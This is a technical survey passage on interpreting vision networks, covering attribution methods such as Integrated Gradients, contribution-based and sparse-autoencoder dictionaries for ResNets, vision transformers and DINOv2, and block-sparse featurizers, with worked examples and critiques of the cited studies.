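Everything CODEC learns depends on the contributions it computes in its second step. Activation times gradient, which takes the least compute, can be wrong when the later layers are nonlinear. If the logit is ReLU(a − 1) and a is 3, this product is 3, more than the logit itself, which is 2. Integrated Gradients gives 2, because the gradient is zero for the first third of the path from 0 to 3. If the logit instead levels off at 1 and the activation is past that point, the product is 0, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.

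Integrated Gradients is more accurate but takes more computation. For all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 and 50,000 images, it took 4.1 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for a variant of activation times gradient.

Integrated Gradients has more than one version for hidden layers. One scales the layer's activations directly from the baseline to their final values, while another scales the input image and follows the activations as they change. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced the second version as *conductance*. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that conductance is equivalent to integrating gradients along the path that the hidden activations take.

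The path can change how much each of two neurons contributes to a logit. Suppose the logit is a₁ × a₂ and both activations end at 1. If they grow together in a straight line, each neuron contributes ½. If a₂ grows as the square of a₁, the first neuron contributes ⅓ and the second ⅔. In both cases, the contributions add up to the logit of 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time from GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network, and compared the drop in the logit with several scores on 100 images. The drop had a correlation of 0.92 with activation times gradient, 0.79 with conductance and 0.07 with activation alone. They caution that this test favours activation times gradient because removing one filter resembles taking a gradient. The low correlation for activation alone supports CODEC's basic premise, whichever of the other two scores is better.

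The choice of baseline can reverse an explanation. In the cushion photograph, neuron 3 contributes nothing when the baseline is zero, although switching it off would raise the zebra logit from 0 to 4. If the baseline is the zebra photograph's activation vector, (2, 2, 0), only neuron 3 changes along the path, and its contribution is −4. CODEC's modes would exclude neuron 3 with either baseline, because they use only positive contributions.

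Experiments on pixels suggest that the choice of baseline also matters in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how well Integrated Gradients ranks the pixels of ImageNet images for a ResNet18. The score was 0.16 with a zero baseline, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines with a modified version of Integrated Gradients and found that their effects varied by network, with no consistent ranking.

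The target matters for similar reasons. A neuron that adds 3 to the logits of both "basketball" and "volleyball" contributes 3 to the highest logit and nothing to the difference between the two. Melander and colleagues tried several targets, including a logit difference like this one and the entropy of the output, which measures the network's uncertainty. Contributions to the difference were about as sparse as contributions to the highest logit, and the SAE reproduced them with an R² above 0.85 in four layers. However, similar sparsity doesn't imply that the same channels form the modes for both targets.

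Melander and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that gradient-based attributions are not causal without further assumptions, and that every such method defines importance through choices like the baseline and the path. Neuron 3 in the cushion photograph supports their caution. CODEC's causal evidence comes from the edits to the network.

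### Following concepts from layer to layer

The earlier *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) worked in the opposite order, building a dictionary from activations and then using *Generalized Integrated Gradients* to trace contributions between the layers of a ResNet-50.

They sampled one position from each of the 50,000 validation images, choosing positions in proportion to their contribution to the output so that backgrounds would not dominate. They grouped the activation vectors into eight times as many clusters as the layer has channels and used the centre of each cluster as a concept vector. They then approximated every activation vector as a sparse combination of these concept vectors.

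To measure how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one, the method scales the earlier layer's reconstruction from zero to its full size. At each step, it computes how strongly the later layer's output points along the later concept, and the gradient of that value with respect to the earlier concept's coefficient. The contribution is the average gradient times the coefficient. As with FaCT, the total describes the network's response to the reconstruction, so it leaves out the reconstruction error.

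For a foxhound, the resulting graph links concepts that Kim and colleagues label "eye", "rounded cone", "dog leg" and "dog body" in successively later blocks. Another graph shows a "bird chest" concept shared by house finches and juncos. Kim and colleagues tested the links on 20 images by deleting earlier concepts in order of contribution, and the later concept weakened much faster than when they deleted concepts in random order. When they inserted concepts, the later concept sometimes rose above its original strength, then returned to it once they added the concepts with negative contributions. These results support both the signs and the ranking of the contributions, but a random order is a weak baseline.

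### What the modes add, and why they are hard to name

Generalized Integrated Gradients would also distinguish the zebra from the cushion. The atom (1, 1, 0) has a code of 2 in both photographs, but it would contribute 4 points to one logit and none to the other. Computing contributions after training an activation dictionary can therefore show differences in how the classifier uses an atom. Training on contributions instead changes which neurons share a unit.

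Suppose neurons 1 and 2 respond equally to all stripes, but only neuron 1 raises the "zebra" logit and only neuron 2 raises the "tiger" logit. An activation dictionary would tend to find one atom for stripes, spread over both neurons, whereas CODEC would tend to find two modes, one for each neuron. The atom shows how the layer represents stripes, and the modes show that the network uses a different part of that representation for each class.

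A contribution mode can also reveal neurons that activate weakly but provide much of the evidence for a class. Of the two neurons at the start of this section, with activations of 10 and 0.2, the first would have a much larger weight in an activation atom. In a contribution mode, the second would have the larger weight if both regularly helped to recognize the same class.

PRCA and DRSA also take the model's response into account, but their units are subspaces of the activations. A CODEC mode is a pattern of products, each neuron's activation times its average gradient, so it can't be subtracted from an activation vector the way an atom learned from activations can. Melander and colleagues had to convert modes into lists of channels before editing the network. The products also depend on the neuron axes. Rotating the activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer would leave the network's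 output unchanged but divide the contributions differently among neurons, so CODEC could find different modes.

To name an activation atom, researchers start with the images that activate it most. The top images for a contribution mode may share a class but no visible part, because the SAE groups channels by their joint effect on the output. For example, the channels for a spider's legs, body and web could all belong to one mode if they usually support "black widow" together. Labeling that mode with the class name would be easy but would not explain what the network recognized. Two modes could also look the same if stripes support "zebra" in one and "tiger" in the other.

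Melander and colleagues look for a mode's visual content by passing gradients from the output back to the pixels through only that mode's main channels. For two seventh-layer modes associated with violins, the maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands in four images from different classes. These modes seem to represent parts that several classes share, although the labels come from inspecting a few pictures.

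Names for modes would be more useful if the same modes appeared in every training run. Melander and colleagues found nearly identical class patterns across random seeds, but they measured this after summing all modes whose correlation with a class exceeded 0.2. The sum can stay the same even if the individual modes change. Larger dictionaries produced more class-related modes, but the sum of these modes did not correlate more strongly with the class, which suggests that some of the extra modes are redundant.

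## What changes in vision transformers

In a convolutional network, the activation vector at each position depends on a neighbourhood that grows with depth. A vision transformer can combine information from opposite corners of an image in its first layer, so the place where an atom is active can be far from the pixels that activate it. The classifier head also may not take the patch vectors as input.

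### Patches, attention and the residual stream

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each into a vector, or *token*. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, and each token has 768 coordinates. Many models add a *class token*, which starts as the same learned vector for every image and has no position in the image.

Each layer adds something to every token instead of replacing it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. A layer adds the output of its attention heads, then the output of a small network that processes each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens. An attention head gives token i the sum

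α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … 

where vⱼ is a linear function of token j's vector, and the weights α are positive and sum to 1. The weights depend on how well token i matches each of the others.

A neuron here is one coordinate of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues gave a reason for expecting features to line up with neurons in convolutional networks, but it mostly doesn't apply here because no activation function acts on these coordinates separately. The coordinates can also be negative, so non-negative matrix factorization cannot be applied to them directly.

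### What the classifier head reads

Swin has no class token. Its head averages the final patch vectors and multiplies the result by the class weights, as in a ResNet-50, so MCD could split its logits without changes. In ViT-B/16, the head uses only the class token's final vector φ. This vector can still be split among neurons, directions or subspaces whose contributions add up to w·φ, but the split provides no map because the final patch vectors don't affect the logit. These patch vectors therefore receive no gradient, so *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) had to apply Grad-CAM at an earlier point in ViT-B/16.

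Finding out which patches supplied the evidence requires going back through attention. Suppose the class token of the running example starts at (1, 0, 0) and reaches its final vector, (2, 3, 1), in a single attention step. It gives a weight of ½ to each of two patches, whose value vectors are (2, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 2). With class weights (1, −1, 3), the starting vector contributes 1 to the logit, the first patch 0 and the second patch 1, for a total of 2.

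This split treats the attention weights as fixed. If we hide the first patch from attention, the second gets a weight of 1, its contribution doubles and the logit rises to 3. The first patch contributed nothing through its content, but it lowered the logit by taking attention weight from the second. Real layers also normalize the vectors and apply the small network, so tracing a logit to patches requires an attribution method even one layer before the head.

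DINOv2 raises a different issue. It learns from unlabelled images and has no class logits, so explaining a classification requires training a separate classifier on its activations. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, describe a linear classifier that reads the average patch vector and the class token side by side. The three cases compare as follows:

| Model | What the head reads | Map of the logit over final patches |
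|---|---|---|
| Swin | Average of the patches | Complete |
| ViT-B/16 | Class token | None |
| DINOv2 with this classifier | Both | Covers only the patches' share |

An explanation of a DINOv2 classification describes the model and the added classifier together. A different classifier trained on the same activations could give the same atoms different contributions.

### Thousands of atoms labelled by hand

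Most studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in vision transformers look only at late layers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on labelled images. They kept SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance, then labelled 200 atoms per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total.

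Atoms in early layers mostly respond to colours, lines and other simple patterns within a patch. One atom in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only if they fit inside a single patch. Atoms in later layers respond more to objects and their parts. For example, an atom a few layers after the first responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

Some types of atom resemble features researchers had already found in other networks. In the ViT's second layer, individual atoms respond to curves at particular angles, and together they cover all angles, as curve detectors in convolutional networks do. Other atoms respond to position, and together they cover the whole image. In early layers, these position atoms are active on particular rows, columns or patches, while in later layers their activity spreads more widely.

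To compare atoms with neurons, Kim, Kim and colleagues rated 640 visualizations per layer as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which kind of unit each one showed. Both they and 16 study participants from outside the field found atoms more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some atoms responded to things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

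The comparison is informative about atoms, but neurons in the residual stream are an easy baseline to beat, because there is less reason to expect them to be interpretable than channels that follow a ReLU. Atoms may not beat convolutional channels by the same margin, although FaCT's user study compared the two in a DenseNet and also favoured atoms.

The *residual replacement model* then links atoms in successive layers into a graph. To estimate how much an earlier atom affects the class logit through a later one, it multiplies the relevant gradients by the earlier atom's activation minus its median. It averages each atom's activation over all tokens to keep the graph small. It selects the atoms in the last layer that are most important for the class, then the atoms in the preceding layer that most affect those, and so on back to the first layer.

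The test of *faithfulness* measures how much of the logit, relative to the average logit of all classes, the selected units recover without the rest. These are averages over graphs of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet images, where 100 percent means full recovery:

| Units in the graph | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
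| Random atoms | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected atoms | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

A short list of atoms thus accounts for far more of the logit than an equally short list of neurons, partly because only a few atoms are active on each token, whereas nearly all neurons have nonzero values. The result also depends on how the atoms are selected. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and without a correction for this, the selected atoms recovered only 74.2 percent in the ViT.

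### Tracing an atom back to pixels with CAFE

The visualizations in the labelling study include the patch where an atom is most active. This works for corners and colours in early layers, but attention can make an atom active at a different patch from the one that caused the activity. Suppose a patch of grass has the vector (0, 0, 1) and attends with weight ½ to a patch showing a dog, whose value vector is (2, 2, 0). Adding half of that value vector changes the grass patch's vector to (1, 1, 1). An atom along (1, 1, 0) can then be active at the grass patch, even though everything it responds to came from the dog patch.

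Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, found many such atoms in CLIP ViT-L/14. One responds to images that suggest despair, but in a picture of spilled pills it is most active on an unrelated patch of background. Atoms of the class token are even harder to label from patches, because the class token has no location and so no most active patch to show.

Their method, *Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation* (CAFE), explains an atom's code in the same way that other methods explain a class logit:

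1. Train an SAE on a layer's tokens and choose an atom and an image.
2. Take the atom's code as the output to explain.
3. Pass its relevance back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer's earlier layers to the image.
4. Label the atom from the image regions that receive the most relevance, rather than from the patches where it is active.

For the third step, CAFE uses AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with rules for attention. Where attention weights multiply value vectors, AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to the weights and half to the values. It then passes the weights' half back to the token vectors that determined the weights. It can therefore assign relevance to a patch for its effect on the attention weights as well as for its content, unlike the split in the two-patch example.

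CAFE showed that one atom in layer 22 responded to the number three, although its active patches had seemed arbitrary. It assigned relevance to three round objects in one image, to two dogs and a person in another, and to the digit 3 on a ball in a third. For an atom associated with knights, the relevance was concentrated on the metal of their armour. For a class-token atom for green images, the relevance came from green areas all over the picture.

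To test these maps, Kim, Han and Kwak started with a blank image and inserted patches in order of relevance, measuring how quickly the atom's code recovered. The code generally recovered faster with CAFE's order than when the patches where the atom was most active went in first. AttnLRP gave the best order, followed closely by Integrated Gradients. This supports the claim that the maps find pixels sufficient to activate the atom, though the model doesn't normally receive images with most patches missing. Naming an atom still depends on someone looking at a few of its maps.

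CAFE also doesn't measure how much an atom contributes to a class. To get one relevance value per token, it takes the length of the token's relevance vector, which discards the signs of the entries. So the resulting map can't distinguish pixels that activate the atom from pixels that suppress it, and its values don't necessarily add up to the atom's code.

### A dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2

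*Into the Rabbit Hull* applies an archetypal SAE, whose atoms are weighted averages of real activation vectors, to the base-sized DINOv2. This model represents an image with 256 patch tokens, a class token and four *registers*, which are extra tokens without a position. The dictionary has 32,000 atoms, about 42 for each of the 768 neurons. On average, eight atoms are active per token, and the dictionary explains more than 88 percent of the variance.

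Fel, Wang and colleagues measure how much an atom matters for a class by multiplying its average code by w·d, the trained classifier's weight on the atom's direction. This product is the atom's average contribution to the logit. They justify it with a theorem that no other score does better under standard deletion tests when the output is linear in the atoms. But the theorem would hold for random directions too, so it doesn't show that these atoms are the right units.

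The choice of images also affects which atoms rank highest. Suppose one atom has a code of 5 in images of rabbits and 0 elsewhere, while another has a code of 0.1 in every image. Averaged over a thousand equally common classes, the first has a mean code of 0.005 and the second 0.1. Averaged over rabbit images alone, the first has a mean code of 5 and the second still has 0.1.

For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three atoms is active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel, Wang and colleagues call these atoms *"Elsewhere" concepts*. They turn off when the animal is removed from the image, even though they look like background detectors. To check that the atoms depend on the animal, the researchers hid random parts of each image, making 8,000 masked copies per explanation, and recorded the atom's activation on each copy. A pixel's importance is the average activation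 over the copies in which it remains visible. The most important pixels were on the animal.

An ordinary map of the atom's activity would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background, a mistake CAFE is meant to prevent. In a summary for the Kempner Institute, Fel, Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that a heatmap of where a concept is active need not show what caused the activity.

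Averaging over patches partly explains why these atoms rank so high. If a rabbit covers a fifth of the patches, an atom with a code of 1 only on the rabbit averages 0.2, while an "Elsewhere" atom with a code of 1 only on the other patches averages 0.8. With equal class weights, the "Elsewhere" atom contributes four times as much. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence this way may also help when part of the object is hidden.

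They interpret the atoms as a learned negation, meaning that the patch is not the rabbit but the image contains one. The masking test supports the second half, but it doesn't establish that the network computes a negation. The version published at ICLR in 2026 is more cautious and mentions evidence distributed outside the object as another interpretation. The SAE's sparsity rule could also produce the pattern. If attention copies "rabbit present" to every patch, atoms for ears and fur may outrank the general atom on the rabbit itself, and the rule would then turn the general atom off there. Comparing the general atom's scores on rabbit patches before and after the sparsity rule would help test this.

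The masking test also concerns what activates the atom, not the atom's effect on the classification, which comes only from the linear score. An "Elsewhere" atom activates only when its object is present in the image, unlike the neurons that Hesse and colleagues studied, which encode the absence of a concept.

The atoms used depend on the task. For segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel, the top 50 atoms all respond to the edges of objects. For depth estimation, the main groups of atoms respond to perspective lines, shadows, and changes between sharp and blurred texture. Classification uses more of the dictionary than either task, which may be partly because it has a thousand outputs.

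Hundreds of atoms are active only on the registers and respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur. Only one atom is active solely on the class token, and it is active in every image. The classifier described above doesn't take the registers as input, so atoms found only there don't contribute to its logits at this layer, even if they describe the image well.

### How the DINOv2 atoms are spread over neurons

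By the Hoyer index, DINOv2's atoms are slightly sparser than random directions but far less sparse than a single neuron, so each atom involves many neurons. The training method contributes to this by making each atom an average of real activation vectors, and whether such an average can lie along a neuron axis depends on the activations. Even without this constraint, there was little reason to expect atoms to align with single neurons in the residual stream.

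The directions of the atoms in DINOv2's dictionary are also more structured than the usual picture of superposition suggests. More pairs of atoms have similar directions than in a random dictionary, and some pairs point in almost opposite directions. If the layer packed in as many unrelated features as possible, their directions would all be nearly perpendicular. One of the opposite pairs represents white shirts and black shirts. An SAE needs two atoms to describe both ends of this line because its codes can't be negative. The two atoms' weights for any class are nearly equal and opposite, so if a white shirt raises a logit, a black shirt lowers it.

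Position is a clearer case for units with more than one dimension. A linear decoder can recover a patch's exact location up to the eighth layer. By the last layers, positional information has shrunk to roughly a plane. Three atoms that are active across the whole dataset indicate whether a patch is towards the left, the right or the bottom. A single two-dimensional subspace would describe position more naturally than three atoms, and block-sparse featurizers learn units of this kind.

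### Tokens as sums of mixtures

Fel, Wang and colleagues propose a different account of these activations, the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*. It describes a token as a sum of mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of reference points, called archetypes, from one group, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A patch of a rabbit might be mostly "rabbit" in a group of animals, mostly "brown" in a group of colours and mostly "fluffy" in a group of textures. All the possible mixtures from one group form a convex shape. The hypothesis is named after the *Minkowski sum* of these shapes, which is the set of points made by adding one point from each shape.

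Under this hypothesis, a concept is a point or region rather than an unbounded direction. A token can move towards "rabbit" only until it reaches that archetype. For a linear head, a group's contribution lies between the smallest and largest values of w·a among its archetypes a, whereas an SAE atom's contribution has no such limit.

The argument for the hypothesis starts from attention, where each head produces a weighted average of value vectors and the layer adds these averages together. The mathematics is sound, but the value vectors are computed from the image, so the proof gives each image its own set of shapes, whereas the hypothesis requires archetypes that recur across images. The layer also adds the result to the residual stream and passes it through further nonlinear steps.

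Fel, Wang and colleagues present three experiments as preliminary evidence, not proof:

- A straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but a path made of short steps between real tokens would stay close to them in almost any curved or irregular set.
- About ten archetypes per image reconstruct its tokens as accurately as the SAE does. The SAE, however, has one dictionary for all images, so the result may mainly show that the tokens of a single image vary in few dimensions.
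- After clustering, the archetypes form groups that tend to be active together. This fits the proposed groups, although clustering often produces visible blocks in other kinds of data too.

Under the hypothesis, the same logit can be divided between groups of archetypes in more than one way. Suppose (2, 3, 1) is the sum of two mixtures, each from its own group. The first is half (2, 0, 0) and half (0, 4, 0), which gives (1, 2, 0). The second is half (0, 0, 2) and half (2, 2, 0), which gives (1, 1, 1). With the usual class weights, they contribute −1 and 3 to the logit. If we add (1, 0, 0) to both archetypes in the first group and subtract it from both in the second, every possible sum stays the same, because the mixing weights in each group add up to 1, but the contributions become 0 and 2.

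No amount of data from this layer could distinguish the two versions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* proves more generally that the groups can't be recovered from one layer's activations alone, and suggests using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow the possibilities. Measuring each group relative to its average would remove the ambiguity in this example, but not in cases where the shapes can be divided in more than one way.

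### Do attribution methods transfer between architectures?

CAFE, PRCA and CODEC each rely on an attribution method, so it matters whether a method that works on convolutional networks also works on transformers. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based models, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They evaluated heatmaps of class logits and did not test neurons, atoms or subspaces as units.

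One test checks whether the highest point of the heatmap falls inside a box around the object. The methods' rankings on different models had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which replaces standard attention with a linear form, was only 0.17. But the test is easy, since a random point falls inside the box 61 percent of the time, and eight of the eleven methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 92 percent on that model. When scores are this close, small differences can reorder the methods, which would lower the correlation even if they all worked equally well.

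A stricter test measures the share of the heatmap that falls within the object's outline, which averages 0.18 for a random map. These are the scores for three methods. Saliency uses the plain gradient, and VarGrad uses the variance of the gradient when noise is added to the image:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
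| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM and VarGrad are equally good on ResNet-50, but Grad-CAM is clearly better on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B and much worse on EfficientViT-B2. EfficientViT's final features are spread more evenly over the image than Swin's, so they give Grad-CAM less information about where the object is. The models also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the benchmark can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. A map that falls on the object may also fail to show what the classifier used, since a classifier can rely on the background.

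Nishankar and colleagues had less success when they tried to measure faithfulness directly. They changed random sets of pixels and correlated the change in the output with the total attribution of those pixels. Every method scored close to zero on every model, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods. They used only 20 random sets per image, so the low scores may be due more to the faithfulness measure than to the methods.

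Methods made for transformers can apply to even fewer models. The published AttnLRP rules cover the standard attention in ViT-B/16 but not the modified attention in Swin or the other five transformer-based models, so Nishankar and colleagues ran AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16. Dividing a logit at the last layer is easier in Swin, but tracing Swin's atoms back to pixels with CAFE would require new propagation rules or a different attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients.

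## Dictionaries whose atoms are subspaces

Each atom of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a single direction, so it takes several atoms to represent a concept that varies in more than one direction, such as the position of a patch in DINOv2. *Block-sparse featurizers* (BSFs) group directions into small blocks and treat each block as one unit. MCD also uses subspaces as units, but it finds a few per class by clustering, whereas a BSF learns thousands for all images and uses only a few at a time.

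### Covering a circle

Suppose two neurons represent the orientation θ of a curve in the image by the activation vector (cos θ, sin θ). As the curve turns, this vector moves around a circle of radius 1. An SAE that uses one atom at a time can only approximate the vector by a multiple of the nearest atom, and the best multiple leaves an error equal to the sine of the angle between them. With evenly spaced atoms, the errors are:

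| Units | Arc covered by each | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 atoms | 90° | 0.71 |
| 8 atoms | 45° | 0.38 |
| 16 atoms | 22.5° | 0.20 |
| 32 atoms | 11.25° | 0.10 |
| One two-dimensional block | 360° | 0 |

Halving the error takes about twice as many atoms, each covering half the arc. Someone labelling the 16 atoms would find units for curves at particular angles but none for orientation in general.

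An SAE that can use two atoms at once needs fewer of them. Three atoms 120 degrees apart reproduce every point on the circle exactly, which may be why DINOv2's dictionary has three for position. But a penalty on the codes discourages this solution. A point halfway between two of these atoms needs a code of 1 on each, whereas a fourth atom pointing straight at it would need a single code of 1. Even with six atoms, a point halfway between neighbours needs codes totalling 1.15, so a seventh atom would still reduce the penalty slightly. The top-k rule has no such penalty, but using a second atom for orientation leaves one fewer for everything else in the image.

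### The cost of each extra dimension

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the covering argument into a theorem. Take a concept whose activation vectors have length t and lie in a subspace of d dimensions. If at most k atoms can be active for the concept at once, and k is less than d, then keeping every error below ε takes at least

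N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. With one active atom, the exponent is d − 1. If no error may exceed a tenth of t, the bound is 10 for a circle, 100 for a three-dimensional concept and 1,000 for a four-dimensional one, each multiplied by its own constant. Allowing two active atoms reduces the last figure from 1,000 to 10. With four active atoms, four are enough, as long as codes can be negative.

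The theorem assumes that k is smaller than d and that the concept fills a patch of its subspace, taking every direction within some angle of a central one. A helix fails the second assumption because it is only a curve, even though it spans three dimensions, so the number of atoms it needs grows like the circle's. Dalili and Mahdavi prove separately that adding a slanted atom to a set of perpendicular ones lowers the average loss when the loss includes a penalty on the codes and the codes are optimal. They acknowledge that this does not prove that top-k training must fragment a concept.

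Their synthetic tests suggest that fragmentation depends on how many atoms can be active. They built activation vectors from four concepts at a time, with known subspaces of up to 16 dimensions, and trained top-k SAEs with 4,096 atoms. When 64 atoms could be active, a 16-dimensional concept involved 32 atoms on average, or two per dimension. When only 32 could be active, it involved 647 on average. The SAE then explained 47 percent of the variance in the concept's subspace, compared with 93 percent when 64 could be active. Four-dimensional concepts involved about eight atoms in both cases.

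In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that trained SAEs rarely represent a concept manifold with a compact group of atoms. They distinguish *shattering*, where each atom covers its own region of the manifold, from *dilution*, where groups of partly redundant atoms jointly represent it.

Dalili and Mahdavi's other experiments concern language models. In GPT-2, they compared blocks of six directions with SAEs that had the same number of directions and active coordinates. In a test of absorption using words' first letters, the main units for a letter failed completely in 8.7 percent of cases with blocks and 21.4 percent with the best SAE. The blocks preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly less well, and short written descriptions predicted their activity less accurately. These results do not show how common multi-dimensional concepts are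 in image classifiers.

### Sparsity over blocks

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and several universities developed BSFs for vision models in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). They model an activation vector as a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes, much as the Minkowski hypothesis does, and assume that each shape lies in a small linear subspace.

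A block g has b directions, which form the rows of a matrix D_g, and a code z_g with one coordinate per direction. The reconstruction is the sum of z_gD_g over the active blocks. The length of z_g measures how strongly the block's concept is present, and its direction gives the concept's form. For the circle, the length would stay at 1 while the direction changed with the curve's orientation.

The three variants differ in how they compute the codes:

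- The *vanilla BSF* learns a separate encoder and decoder and keeps the k blocks with the longest codes.
- The *Grassmannian BSF* makes the directions within each block perpendicular. Its encoder projects the activation vector onto each block and multiplies the result by one learned number, then keeps the k longest codes.
- The *Group Lasso BSF* shortens every code by a learned threshold and turns off blocks whose codes are shorter than that. With a threshold of 1, the code (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4.

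All three rules allow negative coordinates, whereas with ReLU a two-dimensional block could represent only the quarter of its plane where both coordinates are positive. The rules also depend only on a code's length, so rotating the axes inside a block changes nothing. Individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues use principal component analysis to choose axes for display.

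A probabilistic argument justifies counting blocks instead of coordinates. Suppose each block is active independently with a fixed probability, and an active block's code is equally likely to be anywhere within some radius. With Gaussian noise, the most probable code minimizes half the squared reconstruction error plus a constant times the number of active blocks. Using more coordinates inside an active block adds no penalty, which removes the advantage of covering the circle with narrow arcs.

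### Known shapes and curve detectors

To test whether BSFs recover the right units, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues made synthetic data from 128 shapes. Half were line segments and the rest were circles, discs, spheres, helices and other curved shapes. Each vector was the sum of points from four shapes. For every shape, they picked the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the shape's variance that block reproduced on its own. The three BSF variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99. A top-k SAE scored 0.53, even though it could use as many atoms per shape as the shape had dimensions.

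The data followed the BSF's assumptions exactly and contained no noise, so the test shows that blocks can recover such shapes when they exist but gives little evidence about whether real activations contain them. A more informative result came from a competing method that models each activation vector as coming from one subspace rather than as a sum of contributions from several. Its score rose from 0.38 to 0.88 when the researchers kept its subspaces but added their contributions together.

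InceptionV1, the convolutional classifier also called GoogLeNet, provides the closest thing to a known answer in a real network. Earlier work had found neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, and SAE atoms that respond to the angles in between. A single 16-dimensional block of a Grassmannian BSF stayed active for curves at every angle. As the angle changed, the block's output traced a closed loop, which the researchers split into Fourier harmonics. The first three harmonics, which go round once, twice and three times per full turn, held 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. When the researchers fed the block a pure first harmonic plus noise, the second and third each received only 0.04 percent, so these higher harmonics come from the network.

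Fel, Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the many curve atoms are an artifact of SAEs and not a property of the network. But InceptionV1's own neurons also divide orientation into arcs. A ring of neurons with narrow, overlapping ranges would produce the same kind of harmonics, because a narrow peak cannot be built from the first harmonic alone. The block and the ring of detectors are therefore compatible descriptions of one distributed representation. The block gives orientation a single unit and shows that these neurons belong together, which is hard to see from a list of them.

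### Comparing blocks with atoms fairly

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trained BSFs on the final patch vectors of the base-sized model of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks. With 16 active units, blocks of four reconstruct more than single atoms, but they use 64 coordinates instead of 16. If both methods use 64 coordinates, the SAE has the advantage of choosing any 64 atoms, while the BSF must choose them in groups of four. Neither comparison shows which unit is better, so *Structuring Sparsity* does not rank the methods by reconstruction.

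It compares *description length* instead, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy. The total includes the bits for the list of active blocks, their codes, the reconstruction error and a share of the dictionary. Using blocks saves the most bits on the list. Specifying 64 active atoms out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits, while specifying 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148, although both dictionaries have 16,384 directions.

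With an allowed error of 20 percent of the variance, the Grassmannian BSF needed fewer bits than an SAE at every setting tested. The number of units is fixed along each published curve as the blocks grow, so a dictionary with blocks of four has four times as many directions as the SAE on the same curve. The bit count accounts for the extra directions, but a comparison between dictionaries of equal total size would be easier to interpret. The best block size was usually between 2 and 4, and smaller in larger dictionaries. For the vanilla BSF it was between 1 and 3, so single directions were sometimes the best choice. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues caution that the bit count changes little near its minimum, and they trust the general trend more than any particular size.

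The 20 percent allowance was based on a test in which DINOv3's activations were rounded more and more coarsely. The rounding hardly affected a trained ImageNet classifier until more than a fifth of the variance was lost. But rounding spreads its error over all neurons. A dictionary that misses one concept completely could have the same total error and impair the classifier more on classes that depend on that concept.

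### How many dimensions does a concept have?

A block of 16 directions may not use all of them. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues measure its effective dimension with the *stable rank*, which is the total variance of the block's codes divided by the variance along their strongest direction. Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give a stable rank of 2, and variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 1.5. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off at about 3 as blocks grew to 16 directions.

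In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun tentatively conclude from this average stable rank of 3 across 32,000 blocks that most concepts in vision models appear to have two to four dimensions. But the average can't establish what share of concepts are multi-dimensional, because it would also be 3 if half the blocks had a stable rank of 1 and the other half had a stable rank of 5.

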